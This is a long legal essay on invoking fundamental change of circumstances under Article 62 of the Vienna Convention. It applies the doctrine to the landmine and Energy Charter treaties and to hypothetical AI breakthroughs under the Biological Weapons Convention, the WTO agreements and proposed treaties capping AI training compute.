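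Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged states in June 2026 to recommit to ending the production, use and transfer of anti-personnel mines, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). The vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross said in a statement of 30 November (ICRC, 2026) that any use of these mines, by anyone and under any circumstances, must be condemned.

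Ukraine has kept the suspension in place. Since October 2026, a year after the first objections, Ukraine or any objecting state that has joined the Vienna Convention has been able to request a conciliation commission, but its report would not be binding. The objections still have legal consequences because, if the suspension is invalid, Ukraine breaks the landmine convention whenever it lays an anti-personnel mine, and the other parties may say so without leaving the treaty.

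Finland, at peace, could leave the landmine convention in six months, but Ukraine could not leave while it was under attack. This outcome is uncomfortable, and Kolb worries that states may avoid joining such conventions for fear of being caught at a disadvantage. That fear is reasonable, but if a state could drop the ban when it went to war, the ban would lapse just when armies wanted to use mines, and there would be little reason to negotiate one.

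### Whether a withdrawal clause rules out Article 62

Article 62 can apply to a treaty that has a withdrawal clause. The two are separate routes under the Vienna Convention, and Article 62 makes no exception for such treaties. The 1998 European ruling on Yugoslavia also suggests this. The objectors to Ukraine's suspension did not need to argue that Article 20 excluded Article 62 in every situation.

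The clause does affect how strong the plea is. A supreme-interests clause usually names no particular event, so it is weak evidence that the parties foresaw the one that happened. It is better evidence that they had agreed on a remedy for extraordinary events, namely notice and a wait, and a court would want to know why the wait was intolerable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months' notice in a treaty limiting AI, and the length of that wait would largely determine whether any state needed Article 62. A clause that deals with the exact situation weakens the plea further. If Waldock was right that parties may make their own arrangements for changes they foresee, a state at war cannot use the general rule to avoid a delay that the parties wrote for states at war.

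The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects foreign investment in energy, lets a state withdraw on a year's notice, but the "sunset clause" in Article 47 requires the state to keep protecting existing investments for another twenty years. According to the Energy Charter secretariat's guidance, a state that meets the usual conditions can in principle invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention against the whole treaty, including the sunset clause. A government that wants to close coal plants might argue that climate policy has changed fundamentally since 1994. It would then have to explain how that change affected its duty to existing investors, because the drafters expected governments to leave and included the twenty-year period to protect investors when that happened.

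## An AI breakthrough and the treaties states already have

Suppose that in 2028 one state's AI systems give it a lead that no rival can close. The systems do research in a month that takes other countries a year, run much of the state's industry, and can design new drugs and new pathogens equally well. The government announces that it is suspending the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), on the ground that circumstances have fundamentally changed since it joined them.

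The state could leave under the treaties' own terms. The biological weapons ban lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides its supreme interests are in jeopardy, though it must explain itself to the other parties and the United Nations Security Council. A WTO member may withdraw on six months' notice without giving a reason. But this state pleads changed circumstances because it wants, as Russia did with New START, to stop carrying out its obligations at once and keep the option of coming back.

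### The best case for each suspension

Parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty provides for no inspectors, and lawyers for a state that wanted to leave would start there. They would argue that governments accepted an unverified ban because they thought germs made poor weapons, since a pathogen acts slowly, drifts with the wind and may infect the army that released it. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. Because a state that cheated would gain little, the lawyers would say, nobody insisted on inspections. They would then argue that AI has made that assumption false, because a capable state could now design an agent that spreads predictably and stockpile the vaccine first. On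 this argument, honest parties are exposed to a far worse weapon than the negotiators had in mind, and they cannot tell who is making it.

This argument is respectable because it relies on an assumption that several governments may have shared and on a danger that threatens all of them. It is awkward, though, that the state making the argument is also the one best able to build the weapon.

The trade case needs a different assumption, that every country has something to sell because human work is scarce everywhere. WTO members promise to keep their tariffs below agreed ceilings, to give every member the treatment they give the most favoured one and, with exceptions, not to ban or cap exports. The lawyers would quote the 1994 preamble, which mentions raising living standards and "ensuring full employment". They would argue that members exchanged these promises on the assumption of scarce human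 work, and that the exchange is no longer fair once one country's machines can do most paid work more cheaply than anybody's workers. The leading state also has the more practical complaint that the export rules seem to require it to sell rivals the chips on which its lead depends. Under the equal-treatment rule, it must also give its rivals any tariff cut it gives an ally.

### Whether the parties foresaw it

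An opponent would answer that people have been predicting transformative AI for years, and would cite company leaders' speeches as evidence. The state could reply with the forecasting record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had given that a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

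The same record also helps the opponent. Most of these people expected AI to improve but were wrong about the speed. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. A court could conclude that the warning was public and fairly accurate, and that governments chose not to believe it.

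Article 62 requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and the parties are states. A prediction by an AI company's chief executive does not show what a foreign ministry expected, but a government that has published an AI strategy and funded a national laboratory would have trouble claiming that it was unaware of the possibility.

Nearly all of that evidence comes decades too late for the two treaties in this example, because this condition depends on what the parties foresaw when they made the treaty. Some predictions did exist by 1972. The economist Herbert Simon had written in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had not delivered the impact its researchers had promised. Britain, one of the three governments that kept the records of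 the biological weapons ban, had little reason then to plan for machines that design pathogens. The trade negotiators of 1994 had little more reason to plan for an AI breakthrough. A state therefore has a much better chance of meeting this condition with an old treaty than with one signed in 2026.

The date is less simple for states that joined late. China entered the WTO in 2001 and Russia in 2012, and each consented based on what it knew by then. Parties can also update an old treaty by reaffirming it. At their regular review conference in 2011, the members of the biological weapons ban reaffirmed that its central prohibition applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments. A state that keeps joining such declarations while its own AI improves can hardly claim later that it never expected science to matter, and it risks losing the right to plead the change at all.

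The parties to a treaty may have foreseen that machines would improve, but not by how much. In that case, the wording of Article 62 favours a state that wants to leave. It refers to a *fundamental* change that the parties did not foresee, and parties who expected only modest progress did not foresee a fundamental change. The Danube judgment supports the opposite conclusion, at least for a treaty with provisions for adapting to new knowledge.

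Trade law has a close precedent. Under Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the WTO took over, a government may temporarily restrict imports if "unforeseen developments" cause a surge that seriously injures its producers. In 1947 the United States agreed to lower its tariff on women's felt hats. Fashion then moved to hats with special finishes, which took more labour to make, and imports rose so fast that the United States withdrew the concession. Czechoslovakia complained, and in 1951 a GATT working party decided that a change in hat fashions was not in itself unforeseen, but that the American negotiators could not have been expected to foresee how much this one would affect competition.

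That seems the right approach where a treaty does not deal with the change. It would give the leading state a fair argument that nobody in 1994 foresaw AI on this scale. But the hat case arose under a clause that has its own remedy for unforeseen developments, a temporary import restriction. If Waldock was right that parties may make their own arrangements for future change, a tribunal would ask why the state had not used that remedy.

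The biological weapons ban deals with the change. It covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" and requires the first review conference to take new scientific and technological developments into account. The negotiators had not imagined AI, but the extent of the change hardly matters because they had decided in advance that a new way of making a pathogen would make no difference.

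Kulaga notes a tension between this condition and the next one, which weakens the lawyers' case here. They have to show that a circumstance was visibly tied to the treaty's purpose, but not so visibly that the parties must have thought about losing it. The more evidence they find that the negotiators relied on biological weapons being clumsy, the more likely it is that one of the negotiators asked what would happen when that changed.

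### What the parties' consent rested on

The preamble to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention says that using biological agents as weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". AI does not change that reason. The lawyers argue instead that states gave up the weapons because they were useless. Some military staffs probably did think that way, but it is hard to believe that this was a basis all the parties shared. More than 180 states have joined, most of which never had a biological weapons programme and joined partly to be safe from those that did. On the lawyers' theory, the ban would lapse as soon as the weapons became useful, which is when those states would need it most.

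The trade plea is stronger, because the WTO agreements have broad aims and the European judges in the Yugoslav wine case were willing to infer broad assumptions from such aims. But the precedents involve treaty partners that were breaking up or disappearing. Kulaga mentions another from 1990, when East Germany was about to join the Federal Republic and invoked Article 62 to end a trade agreement with the Philippines. The Philippines accepted that unification was a fundamental change. In the AI example, every trading partner still exists and wants to keep trading.

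WTO members did not promise each other equal gains. Negotiators know that countries often grow richer or poorer under trade agreements. Lawyers arguing that the scarcity of human work was an essential basis of the 1994 agreement would need evidence that governments had relied on it. Such evidence is hard to find in a negotiating record when nobody thought to question the assumption. The argument also resembles the old theory of a tacit condition in treaties, which the International Law Commission rejected as a fiction.

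Timing also matters, because the relevant change would be in the economy rather than in the laboratory. Todd observes that most forecasters expected no large effects on output and employment by late 2026, and that there had been none. A state that suspended its trade obligations because of what its models could do in tests, before they had altered much of what people buy and sell, would be invoking a change that had not yet happened.

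### Harder to keep, or only less useful

The last condition requires the treaty obligation itself to have changed, so a state does not meet it merely by growing strong enough to want to leave.

The biological weapons ban mainly requires states to abstain, which takes no more effort in 2028 than it did in 1972. The value of what they gave up has grown, but India made essentially the same complaint about the dams it could have built on the western rivers. Kulaga reads the condition as a test of undue burden, a milder version of the vital-interests theory. Even on that generous reading, the leading state has little to complain about, because it says it is more secure than it has ever been.

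Article IV of the same treaty is more promising. It requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prevent anyone on its territory from developing or making biological weapons. In the 1970s that mostly meant passing a criminal law and monitoring a limited number of institutes and companies. If an AI model can guide an amateur through the work, prevention might mean controlling who may use such models, screening every order for synthetic DNA and inspecting thousands of small laboratories. AI could turn this duty into a different one, much as the landslip did with the neighbour's ditch.

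The argument would not help the state in the example, though, because a government with the best AI in the world is unusually well placed to find a clandestine laboratory. The argument is strong for a poor country that has no advanced AI of its own and suddenly has to police everyone else's. That country would want relief from Article IV, whereas the leading state wants to escape the ban itself. The two obligations are hard to separate, since no party would have accepted the ban if others could let their citizens ignore it.

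Even the poor country might not need Article 62. The words "any necessary measures" leave a government some choice about how to act. *Change and the Law of Treaties*, a survey by Binder (2024), describes how courts can allow a state a margin of appreciation, or some latitude in how it meets its obligations, when a treaty sets an open-ended standard. A court could decide that a poor country had done what was necessary with the resources it had.

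Most of the trade promises have not changed in character either. A 5 per cent tariff ceiling, for example, still limits tariffs to 5 per cent. The rule on exports raises a more serious problem, because a state that sells advanced chips to a hostile rival may be arming it. Complying with the rule would then create the danger, as complying with the landmine ban did for Ukraine. But the WTO's security exception lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another emergency in international relations. A WTO panel held in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could review whether such an emergency existed, so the leading state might lose if it invoked the exception in calm times. The exception would still be a much better argument than changed circumstances, and it would let the state hold back chips without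 suspending the rest of world trade law.

Promises about services are the most likely to expand in scope. Courts often read a general term in a long-lasting treaty by its current meaning, and Binder gives "commerce" as an example. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's promise to let foreign companies distribute "sound recordings" covered music sent over the internet, because what such general terms apply to may change over time. By the same logic, a promise to admit foreign accountants might cover a foreign AI that keeps the books of a million companies at once.

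A country whose accountants all lost their work that way would have a real argument that its promise had become a different one. The objection is that a term general enough to cover new things was always meant to cover them, so the wider coverage was part of the original deal. That is sound for music files, but less convincing when the term lets in something that could replace a whole profession. Once again, though, the state with this argument is the one importing the AI. The leading state sells the AI and profits from the wider reading of other states' promises.

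### A change the state made itself

The leading state in the example changed its own circumstances deliberately, by paying for the data centres, training the models and putting them to work. Its opponents would say that a state may not bring about a change and then use it as a ground for leaving a treaty.

Article 62 bars a state from invoking a change it caused only if the change resulted from the state's own breach. The drafters considered wider versions of this bar but did not adopt them. Kulaga comes close to reviving one when he writes that a party invoking a change of policy must not have caused it. He supports this with the breach rule, and adds that the duties a state can breach include the duty to perform the treaty in good faith.

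The text of the rule on fundamental change of circumstances does not support a general bar on invoking changes that a state brought about itself. A country that industrializes, discovers oil or invents something has changed its circumstances lawfully, and the drafters had such a country in mind. But it is still useful to distinguish changes in policy from changes in circumstances, because having a capability is different from deciding to use it. The state's AI may be able to design a pathogen, which is a change in circumstances. But the government decides whether to make the pathogen, and it also controls most of what it describes as the new military situation. If the only change is that the government now wants the weapon, it is invoking a change in its own attitude.

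The breach rule may also apply more widely than it first seems to, because it covers any international duty owed to any other party, and both of these treaties have many parties. For the biological weapons ban, investigators would look at how the state learned that its AI could design better weapons. Vaccine research is lawful, but if the state had produced designs for agents with no peaceful purpose, it was probably already developing biological weapons and could not use the results as grounds for suspension.

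States opposing a withdrawal from the WTO would examine how the withdrawing state had funded its AI industry. WTO rules forbid a government to make a subsidy conditional on the use of domestic goods, so a programme that paid laboratories to train only on domestically made chips would very likely be a breach. Stealing a rival's model through espionage might also be a breach, though lawyers disagree about when spying violates international law. Opponents would then have to show that the state's lead in AI resulted from the breach. If the state would have gained the lead anyway, it could still invoke a fundamental change of circumstances. After a decade of spending, hiring and copying, either side would find it difficult to prove what would have happened without the breach.

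### Treaties that technology leaves behind

Lawyers who write about technology and treaties mostly worry that treaties will become outdated, rather than that states will leave them. Binder writes that treaties tend to "freeze" the law at the moment of their adoption, whereas custom changes with what states do. Crootof (2016), in *Change Without Consent*, describes a tension between the need for lasting agreements and the need for flexibility. She writes that states could update two-party treaties fairly easily, but that multilateral treaties and fast-changing norms have made the problem worse. The title of a later chapter by Crootof, *Jurisprudential space junk*, compares treaties left outdated by new technologies to dead satellites still orbiting the Earth.

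The comparison to orbital junk suits Article 62 because a treaty that technology has made pointless stays in force until the parties end it, replace it or all stop treating it as law. Sometimes one party declares a passage obsolete and nobody objects. Kulaga reports that, after the Cold War confrontation had eased and Germany had reunified, Finland's president did this with a reference to Germany as a possible aggressor in the 1948 Finnish–Soviet friendship treaty. Some writers count this as an invocation of Article 62. The declaration worked because the clause had lost its meaning for both countries.

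The two treaties in the example are not obsolete in that sense. A ban on germ weapons becomes more important as the weapons improve, and the other members of the trade treaty would still value their access to the world's richest market. When a state calls such a treaty outdated, the treaty usually still works and the state would prefer that it did not.

A state with a real grievance can ask for a new interpretation before it asks to leave. Binder lists several techniques besides the reading of general terms. Interpreters can take account of newer rules of international law, or of the way all the parties have come to apply the treaty. They can also read a duty narrowly in favour of a state that a change has burdened, but she thinks this has little place in treaties that protect the whole international community. That would presumably rule it out for biological weapons. Judges may not rewrite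 a treaty, so the parties ultimately have to negotiate any change that its text does not allow. In the Danube case, for example, the International Court refused to let Czechoslovakia's diversion count as an "approximate application" of the original plan.

Recent work on AI has focused on keeping states compliant with their treaties. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that many existing treaties will come under pressure as states begin to use AI agents in the fields those treaties cover. It proposes that states build agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. For example, military systems could then comply automatically with the laws of war, and trading agents with export controls.

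If the leading state had built its agents this way and then suspended the two treaties, the agents in its laboratories and customs offices would keep refusing to break them until somebody told them that the treaties no longer applied. Whether that instruction was correct would depend on the disputed plea. If the government alone controls the list of treaties, it can make the agents act on its view of Article 62 by editing the list. Other states would be better protected if a treaty stayed on the list until all its parties, or a tribunal, agreed to remove it.

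### Who would decide

The leading state would first decide for itself whether its plea was valid. Whether it would then have to defend the plea before an outside judge depends on which state it is and which treaty is in dispute.

Russia and China, two of the three most likely candidates, acceded to the Vienna Convention in 1986 and 1997 respectively, according to the United Nations' record of its parties. The United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified, which is strange given how hard it fought over the contents. In 1971 Secretary of State William Rogers reported to President Nixon that the United States and like-minded governments had refused to accept any Convention without an impartial procedure for disputes. By his account, the communist states organized the resistance, and the issue came to dominate the conference, which adopted the conciliation procedure only in the closing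 hours. Rogers hoped that the United States would join in the near future, and Nixon sent the text to the Senate that November. When Syria rejected compulsory conciliation, the United States objected and said that once it became a party, it would refuse to deal with Syria under the related articles.

China and Russia accepted the Convention without the Article 66 procedure the Americans had wanted. China made a reservation to that article. Russia still has the Soviet reservation, under which a dispute over changed circumstances can go to conciliation only if every party to the dispute consents, and the parties must agree on the conciliators. The record lists the same reservation for Ukraine, so Ukraine could presumably refuse conciliation over the landmine ban, even though the waiting period has passed. Russia also rejects the rule that a state can lose its right to leave a treaty by acting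 as though the treaty were still in force. It could therefore argue that years of silence did not count against it, though other states might hold it to the same principle as customary international law.

Several governments have responded to reservations of this kind by refusing to apply part of the Convention. Japan does not consider itself in treaty relations with a reserving state under the articles whose disputes the omitted procedure was meant to settle, including Article 62. Article 62 therefore does not apply as a treaty rule between Japan and China, and the two states would have to rely on customary international law. Iceland, which refused to appear before the International Court in 1972, joined the Convention in September 2025. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Iceland declared that the disputes procedure was inseparable from the rules on ending treaties.

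These reservations matter less for the two treaties in the example. The Vienna Convention is not retroactive, so it does not govern the 1972 ban for any state, and it does not bind the United States in a dispute about the WTO. Both cases would fall under customary international law, which does not provide for a conciliation commission.

The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it. China has none in force, and Russia never gave one. The biological weapons ban has no clause referring disputes to the Court. A party that suspects a breach may complain to the Security Council, where all three have a veto. Britain and Japan have accepted the Court's jurisdiction with some exceptions, so if either were the leading state, another state that had also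 accepted it might be able to bring a case.

The veto does not apply in the General Assembly, so a majority there could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, as the Assembly did in the 1990s on the legality of nuclear weapons. The Court would not need the leading state's consent to give one. The opinion would not bind anyone, but it would give every other government an authoritative answer on whether the ban remained in force.

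The WTO is different because its members accept compulsory dispute settlement when they join. If the leading state raised its tariffs, any member it hurt could ask for a panel. The state would say that there was no longer a treaty to apply. The panel could answer, as the International Court answered Iceland, that a state cannot end a disputes clause by announcing that the treaty is over. It is less certain whether a panel may consider a defence from general treaty law, but there is some support for it. In 2000 a panel in a dispute over Korean airport contracts said that customary international law applies between WTO members unless their agreements exclude it, and then discussed the Vienna Convention's rule on error.

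A panel's ruling takes effect only after the WTO members adopt it, and a losing state can currently prevent that by appealing, because the appeal will stay undecided. The Appellate Body has been unable to take new cases since December 2019, when American objections to new appointments left it with too few members. If that is still true when the panel reports, the leading state can stop the case by appealing. China, the European Union and other members set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it applies only between members that have joined it. Where it does not apply, the states that lost access to the leading state's market would probably raise their own tariffs in return and argue about the legal basis later.

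## An AI breakthrough and a treaty that limits AI

A state could hardly use Article 62 to leave a treaty limiting AI on the ground that AI had become dangerously capable. The article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and governments would sign such a treaty because they expected this change. A state that wants to leave the ban on biological weapons or the WTO agreements can at least argue that nobody foresaw the change, since those treaties are much older than today's AI.

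No treaty in force caps the capability of AI, so the best text to test is a draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a complete one, with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe to do so. In the preamble, the parties say they are alarmed by the prospect that superintelligence would kill everyone and end "all human endeavor". A government that signed this could not later claim that it had never considered the possibility of a breakthrough.

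The members of such a treaty might still have expected a different kind of breakthrough from the one that occurs. They expect AI to advance rapidly if nobody stops it, and they expect the treaty to stop it, but they may not expect a breakthrough by a state that never signed.

### An outsider catches up

Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, but some less capable states have not joined the treaty. One of those states then gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. Finke considers this kind of case one of the likelier ways to satisfy Article 62.

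A lawyer could argue that the conditions of Article 62 are met, though Finke does not go through them. Each member could safely stop because every other state able to continue had also stopped. The outsider removes that assurance, and each month that the members hold back helps it pull ahead.

The argument works best for a treaty whose negotiators believed that all the capable states had joined. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause mainly because an outsider might develop frontier AI, and would leave the clause out if no such outsider existed. If one later appeared, members who had followed this advice would have no withdrawal clause and would have to rely on Article 62. They would, however, have good evidence that they had not foreseen the change, since they had left out the clause because they believed there was no such outsider.

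### A cap of 10²⁴ operations

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows a more exact test. It measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Members may not use more than 10²⁴ of them to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Any training above 10²² needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Members must also keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip used in AI data centres) in a monitored facility, and must ban research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus.

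Suppose the best models the members trained before the agreement took 10²⁶ operations. Two years after the agreement takes effect, an outsider trains a better model with 10²² operations, a hundredth of the cap. By the drafters' figures, 16 H100s could perform that many operations in about a week, and the 16 chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. A member then announces that circumstances have fundamentally changed and that it will train without limit.

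The member can reasonably argue that nobody foresaw a change of this size. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the outsider's ten-thousandfold saving would have taken more than eight years. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the operations needed by only about a factor of seven.

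But the drafters also warned that a major innovation could arrive with little notice, that a different approach to AI might need far less computing power, and that countries outside the agreement might cause it to fail. The articles themselves also provide for change, which matters if a government argues that it adopted them without the commentary. The head of the agreement's technical body can alter the thresholds at once if waiting would be a security risk, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The parties also hold a review conference every three years. In the Danube judgment, the court treated provisions of this kind as evidence that the parties had foreseen the general type of change, so the member would probably lose on this point.

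The member could better argue that the members' consent rested on the assumption that dangerous AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Scher and colleagues say this makes verification practical, and the 16-chip rule and the controls on chip factories would make little sense without it. All the members relied on the assumption, it was true when they signed, and the outsider has proved that it is no longer true. It would also be unwise to argue that their consent rested on the absence of dangerous outsiders. Under the draft, members deny AI chips to non-members and may take action against them, and nobody would write such terms if they assumed that outsiders would never matter.

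However, the agreement also had a more basic premise, that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. A cheaper way to build it does not weaken that reason for stopping, and a member that responds by building its own superintelligence creates a second danger. The plea makes more sense for systems well short of superintelligence, which the cap also covers and which could still decide a war. It would also make more sense under a treaty whose preamble described a balance among the great powers.

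The member would have the most trouble showing that its obligations had changed. The cap would allow it to repeat the outsider's training run, which takes no more than 10²² operations, but the ban on research into more efficient methods and the general promise not to work towards superintelligence would still prevent it. Both only require the member to abstain, which has become more dangerous but takes no more effort than before. Ukraine made a similar argument about landmines, and the answer was that the parties had expressly accepted that the ban applied in wartime. The draft contains no equally clear statement that the limits hold even if an outsider pulls ahead, so the member has some room to argue. But a court that followed Iceland's case would probably decide that the promise had not changed, even though keeping it had become a greater strategic disadvantage.

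A breakthrough might transform one of the treaty's duties, that each member prevent work on superintelligence within its borders. At first this would mostly mean monitoring data centres and a limited number of researchers. If a week on 16 chips is enough, it means monitoring ordinary offices, and after a few more years of progress it could mean monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. A government could fairly argue that it had agreed to inspect data centres and was now expected to inspect households.

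Smaller members would have the strongest version of this complaint, because amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on them. The United States and China could therefore extend the monitoring to household computers without a third country's consent. They would reply that the country accepted this procedure when it joined. Even if the complaint succeeded, it would justify relieving governments of impossible policing, but not letting a state train AI without limit.

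A tribunal would also ask why the member had not used the agreement's own remedy. Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, inside or outside the member states. These start with measures such as sanctions and may escalate to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The draft justifies force as self-defence, which is doubtful because training a model is not in itself an armed attack. Members can agree not to retaliate against one another, but they cannot waive a non-member's protection from force under the United Nations Charter. If sanctions failed, the member might truthfully say it had no lawful way to stop the outsider. That argument would be closer to a plea of necessity, which could at most excuse the member for as long as the peril lasted.

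### A member breaks the cap

Suppose instead that a member secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap, and takes the lead. It cannot use its success as a reason to leave, because Article 62 excludes changes that result from a state's own breach. This exclusion matters more here than under older treaties, because most ways of making an AI breakthrough would breach a treaty that limits AI, whereas WTO members can lawfully make one.

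The other members could rely on Article 60 and would not need Article 62. Under Article 60, if a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every party, any of the others may suspend the treaty for itself without the rest agreeing. The International Law Commission wrote this rule with disarmament treaties in mind. A training cap closely resembles them, since a state gets little protection from staying below the cap if another has exceeded it. The innocent members would not have to show that the breach was unforeseen or that their consent had depended on any particular circumstance.

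But they would have to prove the breach, and the draft makes this hard when the suspect is the United States or China. Inspectors can demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council approves the inspection, and either of those states can block approval. A government could still act on its own intelligence, but if that intelligence were wrong, the government would itself have broken the treaty.

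The law is less clear if a company exceeds the cap without its government's knowledge. Under the draft, a government that discovers such a run must halt and report it. A government that did so promptly might argue that it had broken no obligation and could therefore invoke the resulting change as a ground for leaving. But it had also promised, without qualification, to prevent such development, and a tribunal could hold it to that promise. The argument would also be strange if the government could largely undo the change by ordering the company to delete the model.

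### Safety research removes the danger

Suppose instead that after ten years researchers find a dependable way to make superintelligence safe, most experts accept it, and one member wants to start building. This member has the strongest argument of all that an essential basis of the parties' consent has changed, because the preamble gives the danger as the reason for the agreement and the danger has gone.

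It would still fail the other tests. Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their suggested conditions for ending it include a record of several years in solving problems of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The parties would therefore have hoped for this change, so they must have foreseen it. Staying below 10²⁴ operations would become pointless but no harder, so the obligation would also be the same as before.

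In private law, a party can be released from a contract because it has become pointless. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's 2019 guide to legal tools for agreements made before advanced AI arrives, gives an example from American contract law. A hotel owner pays a country club $1,000 a month so that hotel guests can use the club, and then the hotel burns down and the owner has to leave the business. Under the doctrine of frustration of purpose, the owner no longer has to pay, even though paying is as easy as before.

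Under the treaty test in Iceland's case, the owner would probably still owe the money, because paying $1,000 is the same act after the fire as before. The European judges came close to applying frustration of purpose when they saw no point in trade preferences for a Yugoslavia that was breaking up, but no international court has followed them in a contested case between states.

The member would therefore need the others' agreement. Scher and colleagues discuss the conditions for lifting the halt, but their draft articles leave them out. Under the articles, the agreement has unlimited duration, and any lasting increase in the cap needs the consent of both the United States and China. Either might refuse for fear of losing the race that would follow. The withdrawal clause also fits this case badly. It requires the departing state to decide that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme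 interests, but here the extraordinary event is that the danger has ended.

Finke would avoid this problem by giving the treaty a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Writing the conditions into the treaty at the start has little precedent. Finke looked at eight comparable treaty regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Good criteria would be hard to write, because the state most eager to build advanced AI would also be the first to claim that the danger had passed.

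### Four months or twelve

Both proposals let a member leave because of extraordinary events, but on very different terms. Finke based the four-month notice period on a scenario in which an outsider has just acquired enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready to train. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

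A member would therefore gain little from Article 62. A plea of changed circumstances normally needs three months' notice, so it would save one month if nobody objected, and an objection would start a long dispute. A member would use it mainly to suspend the treaty and return later, or because four months was too long to wait. Four months would be too long if the threat came from the outsider that needs only 16 chips and a week, because it has no data centre to build. Finke acknowledges that the recommended period assumes construction times will not shorten.

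Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, and their other terms make leaving almost useless to a state that wants to build AI. During the year, the departing state must either send all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. It must also help the remaining members certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. If it tries anyway, those members may still take Protective Actions against it. A state that left because it feared a non-member would end up with less computing power than it had as a member.

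The drafters wanted to discourage departures, because one country's exit could lead others to follow and race. But terms this severe make Article 62 more attractive, since a state that left under it, citing a fundamental change of circumstances, would keep its chips. A tribunal would probably reject the attempt, because the parties would have specified what a state must give up if it leaves over extraordinary events, and Article 62 would let it avoid giving that up. But the draft provides for no tribunal. Disputes go to the Executive Council, where the United States and China can each block a decision, so either could plead Article 62 without risking an adverse ruling there.

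Scher and colleagues mention some mechanical alternatives, such as switches that American and Chinese officials could install in each other's chip clusters, letting either side permanently shut down the other's. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. A state that announced a fundamental change of circumstances might then lose its data centres the same day, however good its legal argument. These controls are not ready. The drafters cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a state covertly trying to defeat them. Finke assumes that no such controls are available and that the main consequence of breaking the treaty is a damaged reputation.

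### The AI treaty that governments have signed

Governments have concluded one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit AI capability. It excludes national defence, does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research on unreleased systems. A breakthrough in a military or company laboratory would therefore fall largely outside the treaty.

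The convention was not yet in force in October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories at the time, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China or Russia.

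Once the treaty is in force, a party may leave at any time without giving a reason. Its departure takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since its notice was received, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. A government therefore would not need to prove a fundamental change of circumstances to leave. Proving one would also be hard, because the preamble mentions "accelerating developments in science and technology" and Article 1 requires parties to adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm.

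### Whether a way out makes an agreement more stable

The superintelligence agreement treats departures as a threat. O'Keefe, however, argues that rules releasing parties from their promises can make agreements more stable. He writes mainly about contracts but extends the argument to changed circumstances in treaty law.

O'Keefe gives two reasons. First, people do not normally understand a promise to cover every conceivable future, so enforcing its literal words after a radical change would upset their expectations. The second reason comes from Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield, who argued in an economic study of contract law that the loss from an unexpected event should fall on whichever party could better have prevented it or insured against it. Parties who know this have a reason to take precautions. O'Keefe adds that such rules spare the parties from having to guess in advance who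 should bear the burden of a change they cannot yet describe, because somebody can decide once the facts are known.

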